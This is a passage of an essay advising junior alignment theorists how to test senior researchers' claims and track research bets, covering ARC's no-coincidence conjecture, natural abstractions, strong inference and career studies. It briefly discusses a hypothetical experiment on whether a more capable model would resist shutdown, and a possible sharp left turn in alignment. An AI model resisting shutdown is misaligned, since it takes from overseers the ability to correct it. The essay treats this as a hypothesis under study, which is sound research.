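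The coincidence ARC chose concerns reversible circuits, which turn one string of 3n bits into another so that no two inputs give the same output. Call a circuit special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e^−1024, which is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

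Some special circuits have an obvious explanation. For example, a circuit that flips every bit is special because it turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every special circuit has some explanation. More exactly, it is that there is a procedure for checking a circuit with the help of a hint, where the running time and the hint's length are both polynomial in the circuit's size. The procedure accepts every special circuit when given a suitable hint, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the hint.

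If the 99% were 100%, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Because the statement allows some false alarms, a hint can be a good reason to expect a circuit to be special without being a proof.

ARC discarded two earlier versions. In the first, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. But many random circuits output a constant, so this isn't surprising, and a checker could just try a few inputs. The second version fixed only the latter problem.

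This comes closer than anything else in alignment theory to following the fourth step. ARC wrote that it may lose faith in the idea that networks are explainable and move to a new research direction if the conjecture is false. Hilton thought ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random reversible circuits turned out to be special, because being special would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), who are outside ARC, take a similar view of the stakes in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They write that a true conjecture with an accurate checker would be evidence that interpretability is feasible, and a false one would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common.

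Even so, ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is special by pure luck. Supporters could at best find a checker that seems to work. Critics couldn't refute the conjecture by presenting a strange circuit with a proof that it is special, because the proof could serve as the explanation. Eric Neyman of ARC points out that they could still refute it by showing that every possible checker misses some special circuit, without saying which one. He also reports that when ARC experimented with small special circuits, the structure behind them was obvious.

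The conjecture could also be false for a reason unrelated to explanations, though ARC thinks it is more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason. The circuits are also very different from the networks ARC cares about. One commenter said ARC should show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants.

Dunbar and Aaronson took a first step towards closing that gap by asking when a neural network with random weights behaves like a random function. They follow two inputs through the layers of a very wide network. If the correlation between the two is k at one layer, then at the next it is a weighted average of 1, k, k², k³ and so on. The weight on the first term depends on the average value of the activation function, the curve that each neuron applies to its input. Even unrelated inputs become correlated if that average isn't zero, but if it is zero and the function is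 not linear, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth. The common ReLU function has a nonzero average, but subtracting a suitable constant makes it zero. Dunbar and Aaronson propose using networks in which the correlation shrinks for a new version of the conjecture, where the coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an all-negative output. Their networks are untrained and the argument uses an approximation for large widths, so a version for trained networks is still some way off.

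A junior researcher could contribute to this test without settling it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This gives critics more to attack, because refuting a stronger version would also refute the original if the extra assumption holds. A less successful example is *refuting NCP*, a set of personal notes by awestover, who expected the principle to fail in general. In the notes, awestover formulates new versions of the conjecture to attack, but a later edit above them says that these "don't count". Asking ARC first which versions count would have taken less work.

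AI may also make formal tests faster. When an Anthropic employee announced an AI result on the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, it was verified by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). A theorist with a precise statement can now ask a model to try to refute it before working on it for a month. The theorist still has to talk with the lineage's researchers to decide whether the statement captures what they believe.

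### Criticism of natural abstractions

Claim C assumes that different minds converge on many of the same concepts. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined this agenda in a long post also titled *Natural abstractions*. They separated its main claims and wrote out formal proofs of several of its theorems before criticising its progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They thought it was worth finding out whether minds converge but doubted that Wentworth's theoretical approach was a good way to do so. Wentworth accepted part of the criticism. He said he had been overexcited in one place and had assumed for a while that a short summary could describe any system under certain exact constraints, which is arguably false in general.

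Other critics have attacked the claim more directly. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis in its usual form, which predicts that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on the same summaries. Another critic disputes the favourite example, temperature, arguing that deriving thermodynamics from the motion of molecules requires someone to choose how coarsely to describe the system, so even these concepts do not follow from the physics alone.

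Supporters don't always accept non-convergence as evidence against the hypothesis. In one exchange, a supporter described it as a claim about environments rather than about the minds in them. A confused reader asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis, if not finding systems that had failed to converge. That is the right question to ask before starting a test.

Experiments haven't settled the matter either. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) says it is unclear how far neural networks share a common model of reality, though most results suggest that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge to some degree. Among the possible reasons it lists are that training may favour simple representations and that few representations may be able to handle many tasks at once. A theorist could try to separate these two explanations.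 Under the second, convergence should increase as researchers add tasks. A supporter of C who agreed to that prediction in advance would risk being shown wrong.

### Did language models count against MIRI's arguments?

Language models can now answer questions about human values roughly as well as an ordinary person. One critic argued that this counts against some of MIRI's older arguments. In a 2017 talk by Soares and an online article that the critic attributes to Yudkowsky, MIRI seemed to treat specifying a function that picks out good outcomes as an important unsolved problem. In the critic's view, either MIRI wanted something far better than human judgement, which the critic thought people don't need in order to survive, or it had expected difficulty with a problem that models were now close to solving. The critic agreed that getting a system to adopt a goal remained unsolved, and did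 not claim that alignment is easy.

A defender of MIRI replied that a person's answers to moral questions are not the same as that person's values. A powerful system that optimised for approving answers would find ways to get them that nobody would want. The defender saw the hard part as getting the right concept into a mind and then making the mind's search for plans aim at that concept, and considered this equally hard whether the target is human values, corrigibility or just not killing everyone. They thought MIRI's leaders would have accepted this summary in 2016 as readily as today, but conceded that nobody had explained the idea clearly and that most of the historical arguments relied on imperfect analogies.

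Both accounts fit the old texts. Nobody wrote down beforehand how likely it was that a model would answer moral questions well while alignment remained hard, and it is too late to ask what MIRI would have predicted in 2016. The critic has the better case about the older texts as published, since a reader in 2017 could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. But the result is weak evidence about claim A. Soares had said by 2022 that success of this kind would be weak evidence either way, which amounts to giving the result similar probabilities whether or not A is right. A junior theorist should probably trust MIRI's ability to communicate its predictions somewhat less, and keep about the same credence in A.

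### Any claim can survive a bad result

The problem predates AI. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other parts of the theory, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is false. W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

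Researchers are sometimes right to keep a theory after a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, assumed there was another planet and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same thing when Mercury's orbit deviated, but the planet they proposed did not exist, and general relativity later explained the deviation. The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested judging such repairs by whether they predict something new that people can check or only protect the theory.

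By this standard, ARC's repairs look fairly good. In 2025 ARC adopted the new goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. In the first version, an "explanation" could meet the goal by containing the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring the method to work on randomly chosen questions about the network, which made the claim harder to satisfy. It also reported a method that matched random sampling in tests on networks with random weights, and partial progress on a simple trained network.

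The claim requires the method to be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces the answer from the network's structure, but ARC admits it has no formal definition of the term. If a critic found a case in which no such method could work, ARC could dispute what counts as mechanistic. Anyone testing the claim should first ask ARC to classify a few borderline methods.

In the example about halting on request, a supporter of A could say that the model was too weak, that the two domains were too similar, or that planning exercises don't make a model reason about its own shutdown. Any of these might be true. The theorist can ask which of these problems, if fixed, the supporter expects would change the result, and how capable the model would have to be. "Repeat it with a model that can plan over several weeks, and it will resist" is a repair of the Neptune kind, unlike "It will happen at some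 point." Opponents of A should answer the same questions about their own excuses, such as blaming a badly designed training set if the model resists.

Some disagreements involve more than a single assumption. In one long exchange, a machine-learning researcher predicted that people at MIRI would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he did, and offered to bet on it. His example was whether larger models cope better or worse with inputs unlike their training data. He had expected them to cope worse, but they coped better, and he thought he had learned something. Someone on MIRI's side replied that neither answer mattered, because any generally intelligent AI will handle new inputs competently, and the question is whether its alignment will carry over too.

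A sceptic about experiments can argue that if they could predict the result, it taught them nothing, and if they couldn't, the system was probably too different from a future AI to matter. Another experiment can't refute this argument. But the same participant did name a project worth doing. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, had trained a model to avoid violence in its writing, and researchers could study what the model had learned in place of the intended idea of non-violence, and how that failed in new situations. A theorist who wants Soares's lineage to care about a result would do better to start from a project like that than from a measure of overall performance.

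### Strong inference and adversarial collaboration

In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt argued that some sciences move faster because their researchers work more systematically. In the method he called strong inference, they list several rival hypotheses, design an experiment that will exclude at least one, run it cleanly, and repeat with whatever is left. This helps with Duhem's problem because a repair that saves one hypothesis may still leave it doing worse than its rivals. For the theorist with three claims, it means preferring a test for which A, B and C predict different results to one that only A's supporters would recognise.

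Platt's method requires both a list of hypotheses that includes the right one and an experiment that can rule out at least one of them. Alignment theorists often have neither. If none of A, B and C is the hard part, ruling out two of them makes the third seem more likely than it is. The three claims also don't contradict each other, so a result that supports B doesn't necessarily count against A.

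In an adversarial collaboration, an approach Daniel Kahneman promoted in psychology, people who disagree design a study together and commit in advance to what each result would mean. The Cogitate Consortium used this approach in a large project on consciousness, published in 2025. Supporters of two leading theories agreed on predictions, and independent laboratories collected the data. The results contradicted important parts of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to convert a senior researcher. Still, outsiders could see which predictions had failed, and a junior researcher choosing between lineages could learn from a similar study in the same way.

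Both methods are weakest for claims about systems that do not yet exist. The collaborators can only test a consequence that would appear earlier, and supporters who expect no warning before the sharp left turn may honestly say there is no such consequence. Christiano's question to Alfour about changes in how an AI represents information helps here. If such changes happen often, the two sides can study one now and agree on what should happen to the tools that read the AI's representations. If the change happens only once, in a system nobody has built, they can at least try to agree on why. Without an answer, the theorist should record A as untested and shouldn't lower their credence in it just because it is inconvenient.

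### Testing a senior researcher's claim

A junior researcher who publishes a test of a senior researcher's claim may later need that person to supervise them, recommend them or review their grant application. No one is anonymous in a lineage of fewer than ten people. The senior can also dismiss an unfavorable result by saying that the junior misunderstood the claim. Most readers will believe this, partly because juniors often do misunderstand.

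The theorist can lower the risk of giving offense by choosing the claim carefully. ARC has asked people to tell it if its conjecture is false and runs a public contest to improve its estimation algorithms, so criticism of its work is unlikely to offend. It also helps to do something useful for the lineage first, as Chan, Lang and Jenner did when they wrote out Wentworth's proofs. A harsher review of Wentworth's work calls his technical ideas oversold, and its writer admits to lowering their standards to finish it. A junior theorist who wrote that review would probably get a worse reception.

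Before publishing, the theorist should send the draft to the lineage member who gave the predictions and offer to print a reply, but should not offer a veto. A co-author from another lineage makes it harder for readers to dismiss the test as a beginner's mistake. The theorist can also publish more easily if their funding doesn't depend on the senior researcher.

The pressure can bias the result as well as affect the junior's career. Someone who hopes to join the lineage has a reason to dismiss a result that counts against its claim, and someone who wants to make a name has a reason to exaggerate it. The simplest protection is to have a person with no stake in either lineage score the written predictions against the raw result.

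## Committing to one bet and tracking updates

Most tests in alignment theory shift credences only a little, so a theorist could run several and still be close to their starting credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Eventually they will learn less from another month of comparing claims than from a month of working on one, and betting on one claim while tracking updates becomes the better choice.

A theorist can bet on a claim without being convinced of it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing research based on it. Scientists who cared only about holding true beliefs themselves would have little reason to pursue a theory they think less likely, but those who want the whole community to reach the truth may have good reason to, because somebody should check that theory too. A theorist who bets on A while thinking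 it is probably wrong should say so at the start. Someone who talks themselves into a credence of 0.90 in order to begin will find it harder to take evidence against A seriously later.

### Writing the bet down

The document can be short. This hypothetical example, with illustrative numbers, is for a theorist who decides to spend the 24 months on A.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a system becomes more capable and its concepts change, ordinary training does not keep its goal attached to the same thing. Credence that this is the decisive difficulty: 0.40 |
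| Approach | Study small formal models of an agent that replaces its concepts. Credence that the approach is sound: 0.5 |
| Reasons | Highest credence of the three claims; few people still work on it; good fit with the theorist's mathematics |
| Month 6 | A model in which the old goal has at least two reasonable translations into the new concepts |
| Month 12 | A proved condition under which only one translation is possible, or a proof that the most obvious condition fails |
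| Exit conditions | Both milestones missed; a published result that makes the problem easy or irrelevant; five other people working on it full time |
| Outside reader | A former ARC fellow, for half a day at each checkpoint |
| Way out | Two months' money held back; notes that someone working on C could use |

The document has two credences, one that A is the hard part and one that the approach is sound, because the theorist could be wrong about either. "Sound" means that the approach can make real progress on the chosen problem within about two years. Even if it can, the problem could turn out not to matter. The theorist would learn almost nothing about that from a missed milestone, so evidence about whether A is the hard part has to come from elsewhere, such as a lineage test.

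Listing the reasons separately helps because they can stop applying at different times. If half the case for choosing A was that few people worked on it, the case weakens when five more researchers join, even if the work is going well. If the main reason was personal fit, the theorist should reconsider after finding that they dread the mathematics.

A milestone should be something another person can check with a yes or no, which rules out "understand changing concepts better". At the start, the theorist also writes down how likely they are to reach each milestone if the approach is sound, and how likely if it isn't, because by month 6 it is easy to misremember having expected less.

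The outside reader should come from another research lineage. A colleague who shares the theorist's assumptions may not notice that a toy model has the desired answer built in, and may want the theorist to stay with the current bet. The reader only has to judge whether the milestone was met, so even someone who thinks all work on A is misguided can check a proof or say whether the two translations in the month 6 model are really different. The theorist and reader should agree beforehand on how to judge borderline cases, such as a proof with one unproved lemma.

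Benson-Tilsen, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, advises people to keep "lines of retreat" open as far as they can. He expects the most important problems to attract less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators, because outsiders have trouble seeing what the work is about. He suggests balancing this with some work that is easier to explain, and warns that people often make unnecessary sacrifices. Keeping a retreat open takes money and time away from the main bet. Two months' money is a twelfth of the grant, and an afternoon of programming each week leaves less time for theorems. This is probably worthwhile for most junior researchers, since someone who can't afford to stop working on a bet will find reasons to continue.

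### What to track when success is far off

Neither milestone in the example would come close to solving alignment. A theorist needs smaller signs of progress, and most of these are easy to fake without meaning to.

A theorist can measure progress by listing at the start the five statements whose truth they would most like to know, then counting only those they settle. This is better than counting every proved result, because they can always prove an easier lemma. A counterexample counts as much as a proof. If they replace a statement on the list, they should record why, since drifting towards statements they can already prove is a sign of trouble.

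Removed obstacles are a better measure of progress. The theorist can keep a dated list of the obstacles blocking the plan and mark at each checkpoint which are gone and which have split into smaller ones. Growth in the list is normal during the first few months. If it is still growing after a year and the new obstacles are as large as the old ones, the approach may be moving the difficulty around without reducing it.

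Another sign is that other people use the work, meaning that they change a proof, a definition or an experiment because of one of its results. A mention in a list of related papers doesn't count. Use by someone from another lineage counts for more. This sign comes late, so its absence in the first year means little, especially when fewer than ten people work on the subject.

Surprises are informative much earlier. Before each attempt at a proof, the theorist writes down the probability that it will work. If they expect 12 of 20 attempts to succeed and only 4 do, they understand the problem less well than they thought and should make their forecasts for the next checkpoint less optimistic. A good surprise is an unplanned consequence, as when a definition invented for one example turns out to explain another. Benson-Tilsen recommends asking what one will probably wish one had thought of sooner.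 This question is useful at a checkpoint because the answer is often a doubt the theorist has had for months.

### How much a missed milestone should count

In the example, the theorist starts with a credence of 0.5 that the approach is sound. Each milestone has a probability of 0.6 if it is sound and 0.2 if it isn't, so the probabilities of a miss are 0.4 and 0.8. After one miss the new credence is

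0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20 / 0.60 ≈ 0.33.

A second miss lowers it to 0.20. Meeting the first milestone raises it to 0.75, and meeting one and missing the other, in either order, leaves it at 0.60.

The theorist can use the same probabilities to compare rules for stopping.

| Rule | Sound bets abandoned | Unsound bets kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the first milestone is missed | 40% | 20% |
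| Stop if the first two are both missed | 16% | 36% |
| Stop if the first three are all missed | 6% | 49% |

The middle rule is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't very strict. About 70% of the bets that survive it are sound, compared with 50% at the start.

The choice of milestone matters as much as the rule. Theorists tend to set ambitious goals. If a sound approach has only a 0.3 probability of meeting each milestone and an unsound one has a 0.1 probability, two misses lower the theorist's credence in the approach only to about 0.38. A theorist who stops after two misses would then abandon 49% of sound bets. A milestone is useful for deciding whether to stop when a sound approach would usually meet it and an unsound one usually wouldn't. The theorist can keep the ambitious goals on a separate page and treat meeting one as unusually good news.

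These figures also assume that the two misses are independent, given whether the approach is sound. If the theorist was ill for most of the year, or one unproved lemma blocked both milestones, the second miss is much weaker evidence. If the first miss made the second certain, the second adds no evidence and the credence should stay at 0.33.

A theorist should also compare the bet with the best alternative. If the two credences in the document are independent, their product is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 at the start and about 0.13 after a miss at month 6. A fresh start on B, with the same 0.5 for its approach, gives 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.18. Staying leaves 78 weeks, and moving leaves 75 after three weeks of onboarding. Moving therefore looks better after a single miss, with about 13.1 expected useful weeks compared with 10.4 for staying. Staying would be worthwhile only if six months of experience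 made each remaining week on A worth about 26% more than a week on B.

### Depth and switching in scientific careers

Studies of other sciences suggest that early depth is associated with success, although none of them covers alignment theory. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, 2019) studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They linked two papers by the same physicist if the papers shared at least one reference, and treated each large cluster of linked papers as a topic. They then measured how often physicists changed topics from one paper to the next.

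The most productive tenth switched topics less than average during their first 12 years and more than average later. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. Zeng and his co-authors suggest that early switching may be a symptom of a problem, because people leave topics that bore them or prove too hard. If so, forcing oneself to stay on a bad topic would not help.

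The evidence from biomedicine is a little stronger because it compares researchers with themselves at different times. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022) divided the careers of 29,197 researchers into three-year periods and measured how concentrated each person's work was on their main topics. A one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation was associated with about 25% more citations per paper, and up to 75% more early in a career. Specialists in this sense can be interdisciplinary. For example, someone who always works at the intersection of Alzheimer's disease, electrophysiology and drug discovery counts as highly specialised.

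de Rassenfosse and colleagues also found that people who changed direction more from one three-year period to the next tended to have more impact in the later period. This isn't necessarily in conflict with the physicists' results, which concern switching from one paper to the next. A theorist who concentrates on one bet for two or three years and is then willing to move would fit both findings fairly well. But neither study tested such a plan, and the biomedical paper says its result about changes of direction is not causal.

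A junior theorist's early commitments also don't have to last, and many successful physicists had first bets that failed. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* (Horlings and Gurney, 2012) traced the publications of 43 condensed matter physicists. During their doctorates they worked in one problem area, often unconnected to their later work. As postdocs they tried several areas and dropped those that yielded little, and as professors they had more stable portfolios.

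Moving a long way does seem to have a downside, which Hill and colleagues described as a "pivot penalty" in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. According to the summary in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), established researchers who move to a new research community have less success in publishing and are cited less, apparently because their expertise, reputation and contacts belong to the old one.

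Changing field can hurt even beginners, who have less of all three to lose. Xiang and colleagues studied 171,347 doctoral applications to one large university, where 38.5% of applicants were changing field. After allowing for grades and other differences, the average change lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a baseline of 15.0%. Among those who enrolled, it lowered the graduation rate by 10.7%. The researchers found no compensating advantage in publications or citations, either on average or, by their main measure, among the most successful students.

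These penalties look bearable for a junior theorist. Moving from A to B is also a much smaller change than moving from physics to sociology, since researchers in both lineages use similar mathematics and read each other's posts. Xiang and colleagues estimate that a recommender who publishes in the target field removes about three quarters of the penalty in admissions, though by their main measure this effect could be due to chance. If the estimate is right, the outside reader could also help the theorist switch by recommending them, because that reader will already have seen their work at two checkpoints.

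Like the studies of mentors, these papers measure careers, and citations do not show whether an idea is true. de Rassenfosse and colleagues treat citations as partly a measure of social standing, and they do not claim that the rewards for specialising are good for science. They also warn that the benefits may differ in fields with small teams and few papers, such as mathematics. Everyone in their main sample had published at least 100 papers, so anyone who specialised early in a topic that collapsed, and then left research, would be missing from it.

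### Where one more theorist helps most

A bet that is poor for an individual's career may still be good for the field. Suppose nine theorists work on a crowded programme that has a 0.50 chance of success, and a tenth would raise the chance to 0.51. On a neglected programme, the same person would create a chance of 0.10 where there was none. If the programmes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds becomes

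1 − 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.55.

With these illustrative numbers, the neglected programme is the better choice whenever the tenth theorist gives it more than a 0.02 chance.

The result changes if the programmes are related. If they cannot both succeed, the combined chance is 0.60. If the neglected programme could succeed only when the crowded one would too, the tenth theorist adds nothing. A neglected variation on a crowded approach may be close to this last case, because whatever makes the approach fail probably makes the variation fail too.

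Kitcher worked out a more general version with a story about chemists who want the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray crystallography gives each of them a better chance than guesswork and model-building, so they all use it, and in the story they are still working on the problem. Kitcher supposes that a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. For simplicity he assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N workers in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

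n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

With ten theorists and the illustrative values p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.3, the formula gives about 5.9, so six should use the better method and four the other. This split gives a success probability of about 0.63, compared with 0.48 if all ten use the better method. If k is only 0.05, each theorist adds so little that ten can't fully exploit even one method, so all of them should use the better one.

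Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of people before they make much progress. Splitting the group is a mistake if the better method needs everyone available to reach its full potential. A direction that needs three people to get going may offer a junior theorist working on it alone much less than a 0.10 chance.

Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that the forces needed to move the continents were impossibly large. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if they were unreasonable. He also argues that motives other than love of truth, such as the wish for glory, can help spread researchers across competing theories.

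Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were, is especially good at distributing effort efficiently among research programmes. The rule is harder to apply in alignment theory because researchers don't agree on what would count as having solved the hard part. Jobs, grants and mentors probably have more influence on who works on what. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, similarly argues that the distribution of effort in science as a whole depends on institutions as well as on an invisible hand.

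Other philosophers doubt that such models support Kitcher's and Strevens's conclusions. Michael Weisberg reports on his project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of the models' key assumptions and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models cannot support the claim that the priority rule produces the best division of labour. Romero's *Novelty versus Replicability* adds that the rule discourages people from repeating each other's work. That would be a serious problem in a field where mistaken proofs can go unnoticed.

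Simulations have not settled whether diversity helps. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled scientists exploring an unknown landscape of research approaches, some as "followers" and others as "mavericks" who avoided what had already been tried. The mavericks made the followers more productive, so a mixed population was ideal in many fields. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, replied that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. They also argued that Weisberg and Muldoon had made errors and had not shown that dividing the work helps science find the truth.

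In Kevin Zollman's 2010 model, if everyone sees every result immediately, an unlucky early run can persuade a whole community to drop the better theory, a risk that is familiar in alignment. Limiting communication, or having scientists with very stubborn beliefs, keeps the better theory alive longer. With both, the community may never agree on the truth, so Zollman concluded that diversity should be temporary. In 2017 Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that the benefit of limiting communication is not robust to changes in the model's parameters. These models are not a good reason for a theorist to stop reading other people's work.

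The arithmetic about the tenth theorist is still correct if its inputs are, but nobody knows those inputs. Kitcher's formula requires the total number of workers, how promising each method is, and how quickly extra workers help. In alignment theory, people can estimate only the number of workers. A junior researcher can reasonably act on a tenfold difference in the number of people working on two problems, but not on a difference between eight and twelve.

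The argument from the whole field can also conflict with an exit condition. Suppose two missed milestones cut the credence in a neglected approach from 0.50 to 0.20, and the approach's chance of success falls in proportion, from 0.10 to 0.04. Staying would give the field a combined chance of success of 0.52, still slightly better than the 0.51 from joining the crowded programme. But starting on another neglected programme with a 0.10 chance would give 0.55. On these numbers, the theorist should switch to the other neglected programme rather than the crowded one.

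### Why people stay too long

The months already spent on a bet are no reason to continue, since they are gone either way, but the skills and notes gained can be, because they make the next year's work faster. The two are easy to confuse, so the theorist can imagine advising a stranger who has the same skills, notes and contacts but no history with the project. If they would tell the stranger to work on a different bet, they are probably staying because of the time already spent.

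Updating is harder when a bet has become part of a researcher's identity. Benson-Tilsen says people often go years without questioning the assumptions that determine what they work on, and by then are too stuck in a research life built on them to change. He tells researchers to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding. He would also prefer that people openly decide the hard problems require too much sacrifice, rather than take a related job and persuade themselves that it addresses those problems.

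Announcing a bet publicly could help, because friends may ask about the checkpoints, or hurt, because the theorist may become known as the person who works on A. Publishing the exit conditions with the announcement is safer. A theorist who then stops after two missed checkpoints, as they said they would, has less to explain.

Income is the most practical obstacle to changing direction. If a theorist's salary, visa and references all come from one lineage, giving up its claim could mean losing all three. Before accepting a grant, the theorist can ask whether it would continue if they changed direction at a checkpoint, and can attach the exit conditions to the application. If the funder objects, that helps the theorist judge how free they would be. In programmes such as MATS, where an extension requires the mentor's endorsement, a second referee from another lineage gives some protection.

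People also leave too early. Work on a neglected problem is lonely, and after a bad month almost any other direction looks attractive, so the theorist should agree not to reconsider the bet between checkpoints unless an exit condition is met. Illness or serious unhappiness is a good enough reason to stop at any time.

### Refine, and a change of direction in public

In 2022 Conjecture paid five newcomers to spend three months forming their own research bets in a programme called Refine. Refine's founder, Adam Shimi, explained the reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought that none of the existing approaches looked like a full solution, so the field needed many more. But newcomers usually learn from a senior researcher and absorb that person's way of seeing the problem. Refine therefore used a generalist mentor, Shimi himself, who was supposed to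 find both merits and flaws in almost any approach.

The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how one can know anything about alignment. They spent the other ten proposing ideas, discussing them with Shimi and writing. After each discussion they continued with an idea unless it was irrelevant or not a priority, or nobody could see how to improve or extend it. In those cases they closed the idea and wrote something about it before moving on. This is a good rule for the small decisions inside a tracked bet. The write-up makes the theorist less likely to return to the same dead end a year later, and somebody else may see an extension the theorist missed.

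Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi judges that none of the five participants reached that goal. Two were pursuing their own bets, though these were not radically different from established approaches, and one was still working on theirs. Another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They had published about 25 posts, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end. He notes that some participants already worked in alignment and that other researchers gave negative feedback.

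Shimi blamed the way he had run the programme. He had advertised mainly to people in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, who were alike in many ways, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants were strong in the traits he thought independent researchers need, such as producing their own ideas and being able to make mistakes and learn from them, but each was weak in at least one. He also thought he should have started with explicit exercises, a quick survey of existing work and a determined attempt to find holes in everyone's model of alignment.

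Someone who had discussed Refine with him replied that it was harsh to judge the programme only by whether it produced new directions. This person expected very few participants to find one, even if the organisers did everything right, and thought the most common kind of success would be a variation on an existing approach. Another person suggested asking whether established researchers thought the participants were well on the way to something new. Both thought three months was too short.

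The reply is fair, and five people are too few to show much. If each participant had a 10% chance of forming a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none about 59% of the time. Refine also had no comparison group. Still, its results suggest that a junior theorist shouldn't expect to invent a worldview in a summer. A better first bet is probably to start from an existing claim and change one part of it, as two participants more or less did.

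Shimi then stopped running Refine. He explained that aiming properly at the target would take much more effort, and that MATS was already training conceptual researchers well. He had also come to doubt the target itself, because creating new researchers leaves the next generation to work out what has to be done to solve alignment, and he thought he had a way to work on that question directly. He went back to his team at Conjecture, which studied why alignment is hard and how researchers could deal with the difficulty. He considered that work more fundamental and more neglected, and thought most people who train researchers were better at training than he was.

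These reasons match the entries in a bet document fairly closely. A result fell short of the goal, other people had moved into a neglected area, and an alternative looked better. It helped that Shimi had other work to move to and an income that didn't depend on Refine continuing. That is also a reason to read his account with some caution, because the work he judged more important was his own team's. Stopping after three months is easier than leaving a research direction after ten years, as Soares did when he turned to politics. Shimi could have answered his critics more easily if the July 2022 post had said how many new agendas, out of five, would be enough.

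## Choosing between the strategies and combining them

Three rotations, a three-month lineage test and a two-year tracked bet would take 33 months, so a theorist with 24 months has to shorten or drop something. The table compares the four strategies, with rough, illustrative estimates of how many months each takes.

| Strategy | What it assumes | Months | What it teaches | What it leaves if the worldview is wrong | Usual failure |
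|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Mentors from different lineages will accept short visits | 2 per mentor | What each lineage counts as evidence | Contacts, and accounts of the other worldviews | Believing the last mentor |
| Shared problem | The worldviews need the same result | 1 to find, 12 or more to work on | Where several plans get stuck | A result that another worldview can use | Leaving out the hard part |
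| Lineage test | The claim has a consequence people can check now | 1 to 3 | Whether one claim deserves more or less credence | A published result against the claim | Supporters dismiss the result |
| Tracked bet | Progress will show within about a year | 12 to 24 | One subject in depth | Skills, and notes if the theorist kept them | Staying too long |

A theorist who gives their favourite claim a credence of 0.40 thinks it is probably false, so it matters how useful a strategy's results would be in that case. A tracked bet would produce the least useful results. Unusually, a lineage test can be most useful when the claim is false.

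The strategies also help each other, mostly when a theorist does the rotation first, then the test, then the bet. A mentor from the rotation may agree to write predictions for the test, and the theorist may use the result to choose which bet to make. A theorist who has already spent 18 months on A can still test it, but has little time left to act on the result.

### Funding, mentors, tests and credences

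Funding rules out more options than anything else. Suppose a theorist has W weeks and is deciding whether to start with three two-month rotations. With the earlier assumptions (three weeks of onboarding for each mentor, and a 0.40 chance that the favourite claim is right), the theorist must choose the right claim afterwards with a probability of at least

0.40 × (W − 3) / (W − 20).

This gives the earlier figure of 48% for 104 weeks, and 61% for 52 weeks. Below about 31 weeks it exceeds 100%, so even a theorist who finished the rotations knowing the answer would have done better to start work immediately. Someone with a year of funding should therefore do at most one rotation, and someone with six months should skip rotations unless their main aim is to find a job.

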